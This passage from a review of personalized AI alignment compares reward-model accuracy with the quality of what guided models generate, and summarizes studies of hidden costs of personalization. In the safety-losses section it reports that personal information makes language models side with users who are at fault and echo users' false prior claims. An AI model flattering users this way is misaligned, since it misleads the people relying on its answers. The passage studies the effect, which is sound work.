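Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, so *PRISM-X* does not show whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, using Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and paper titles. In each comparison, the preferred title is the one the researcher wrote for the abstract, and the rejected one comes from a similar paper by someone else. They trained reward models on data from 485 researchers and tested them on 126 new ones, who had about 49 comparisons each.

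They then used each reward model to guide a language model as it wrote new titles. At each step, the method combines the language model's probability for each candidate word with the reward model's score for the text so far. They compared the generated titles with the real ones using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap. The table shows results for the largest language model, which has 7 billion parameters.

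| Method | Accuracy in ranking titles | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| No reward model or examples | | 45.5 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples in the prompt | | 48.9 |

The pooled model ranked titles 33 points more accurately than PReF, but titles written with the two models' help were almost equally close to the real ones. Across methods, ranking accuracy and word overlap had a slightly negative correlation for every size of language model. Retrieving relevant examples and putting them in the prompt worked better than any reward model when the language model had 3 or 7 billion parameters, while the best reward models did better than retrieval at 0.5 and 1.5 billion. Larger models are better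 at learning from examples, so retrieval probably has a bigger advantage with today's chatbots.

Rezk and colleagues also used a reward model to evaluate titles it had guided. The pooled model scored these titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the guided titles' word overlap was only half a point higher.

Pref-LaMP is an unusual test of personal taste because the rejected title belongs to a different paper. A model can rank the titles by checking which one fits the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style. This may be why the pooled model did so well, and why ranking accuracy is such a poor measure of the writing. Guiding each word is also harder for a reward model than judging complete answers, and a good title may share few words with the real one. The result applies most directly to word-by-word guidance, and may not hold for best-of-N sampling or for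 chat.

The accuracy of ordinary reward models is also only weakly linked to the quality of the language models trained with them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) covers eight strong reward models whose accuracy on its benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. The language models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on later tests, and the highest-scoring one was trained with the least accurate reward model.

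The choice of benchmark affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of models trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge, which matched the goal, explained more than 60%.

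Ma and colleagues claim a similar advantage for Personalized RewardBench. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on each benchmark and by the quality of the answers they led to, as graded by a language model. With best-of-16 sampling, the rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for Personalized RewardBench and 0.09 for the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench. After they trained a small chatbot with each reward model, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.14. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results don't show that either benchmark predicts which reward model will produce better answers. The six were also general reward models, with no information about the user.

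### Losses in safety and accuracy

People can prefer a personalized model's answers even when the model has become worse at things they would not think to test. In the tests by Dong and colleagues described earlier, fitting a reward model to individual simulated raters lowered its performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, while fitting it to the five real Reddit workers lowered it very little.

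The contrast may arise because training on the simulated raters' choices changes the model more than training on the Reddit workers' choices. The simulated raters have sharply different tastes, whereas the model had little individual taste to learn from the Reddit workers. Real people with stronger individual tastes might cause larger losses, but five workers judging summaries are not enough evidence to tell. The researchers also measured the losses against the reward model before fine-tuning, and a pooled model trained on the same simulated choices might have lost some ability too.

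Adding personal information to prompts carries a similar risk. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on rewritten questions from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, whose answers do not depend on who is asking. They added a user profile, records of past conversations, or both. Profiles lowered accuracy the most. In other tests, including some with Reddit posts by people who were clearly at fault in a dispute, personal information made the models more likely to side with the user. The profiles were partly real and partly synthetic, and language models wrote all the records of past conversations.

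*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) traces some factual errors to the user's history, which pulls answers toward what the user has said before, even when it is false. A reward model fitted to one person's choices could likewise reward false answers if that person tends to choose answers that confirm their mistakes. Testing for this requires questions with known answers, as well as the comparisons the person judges.
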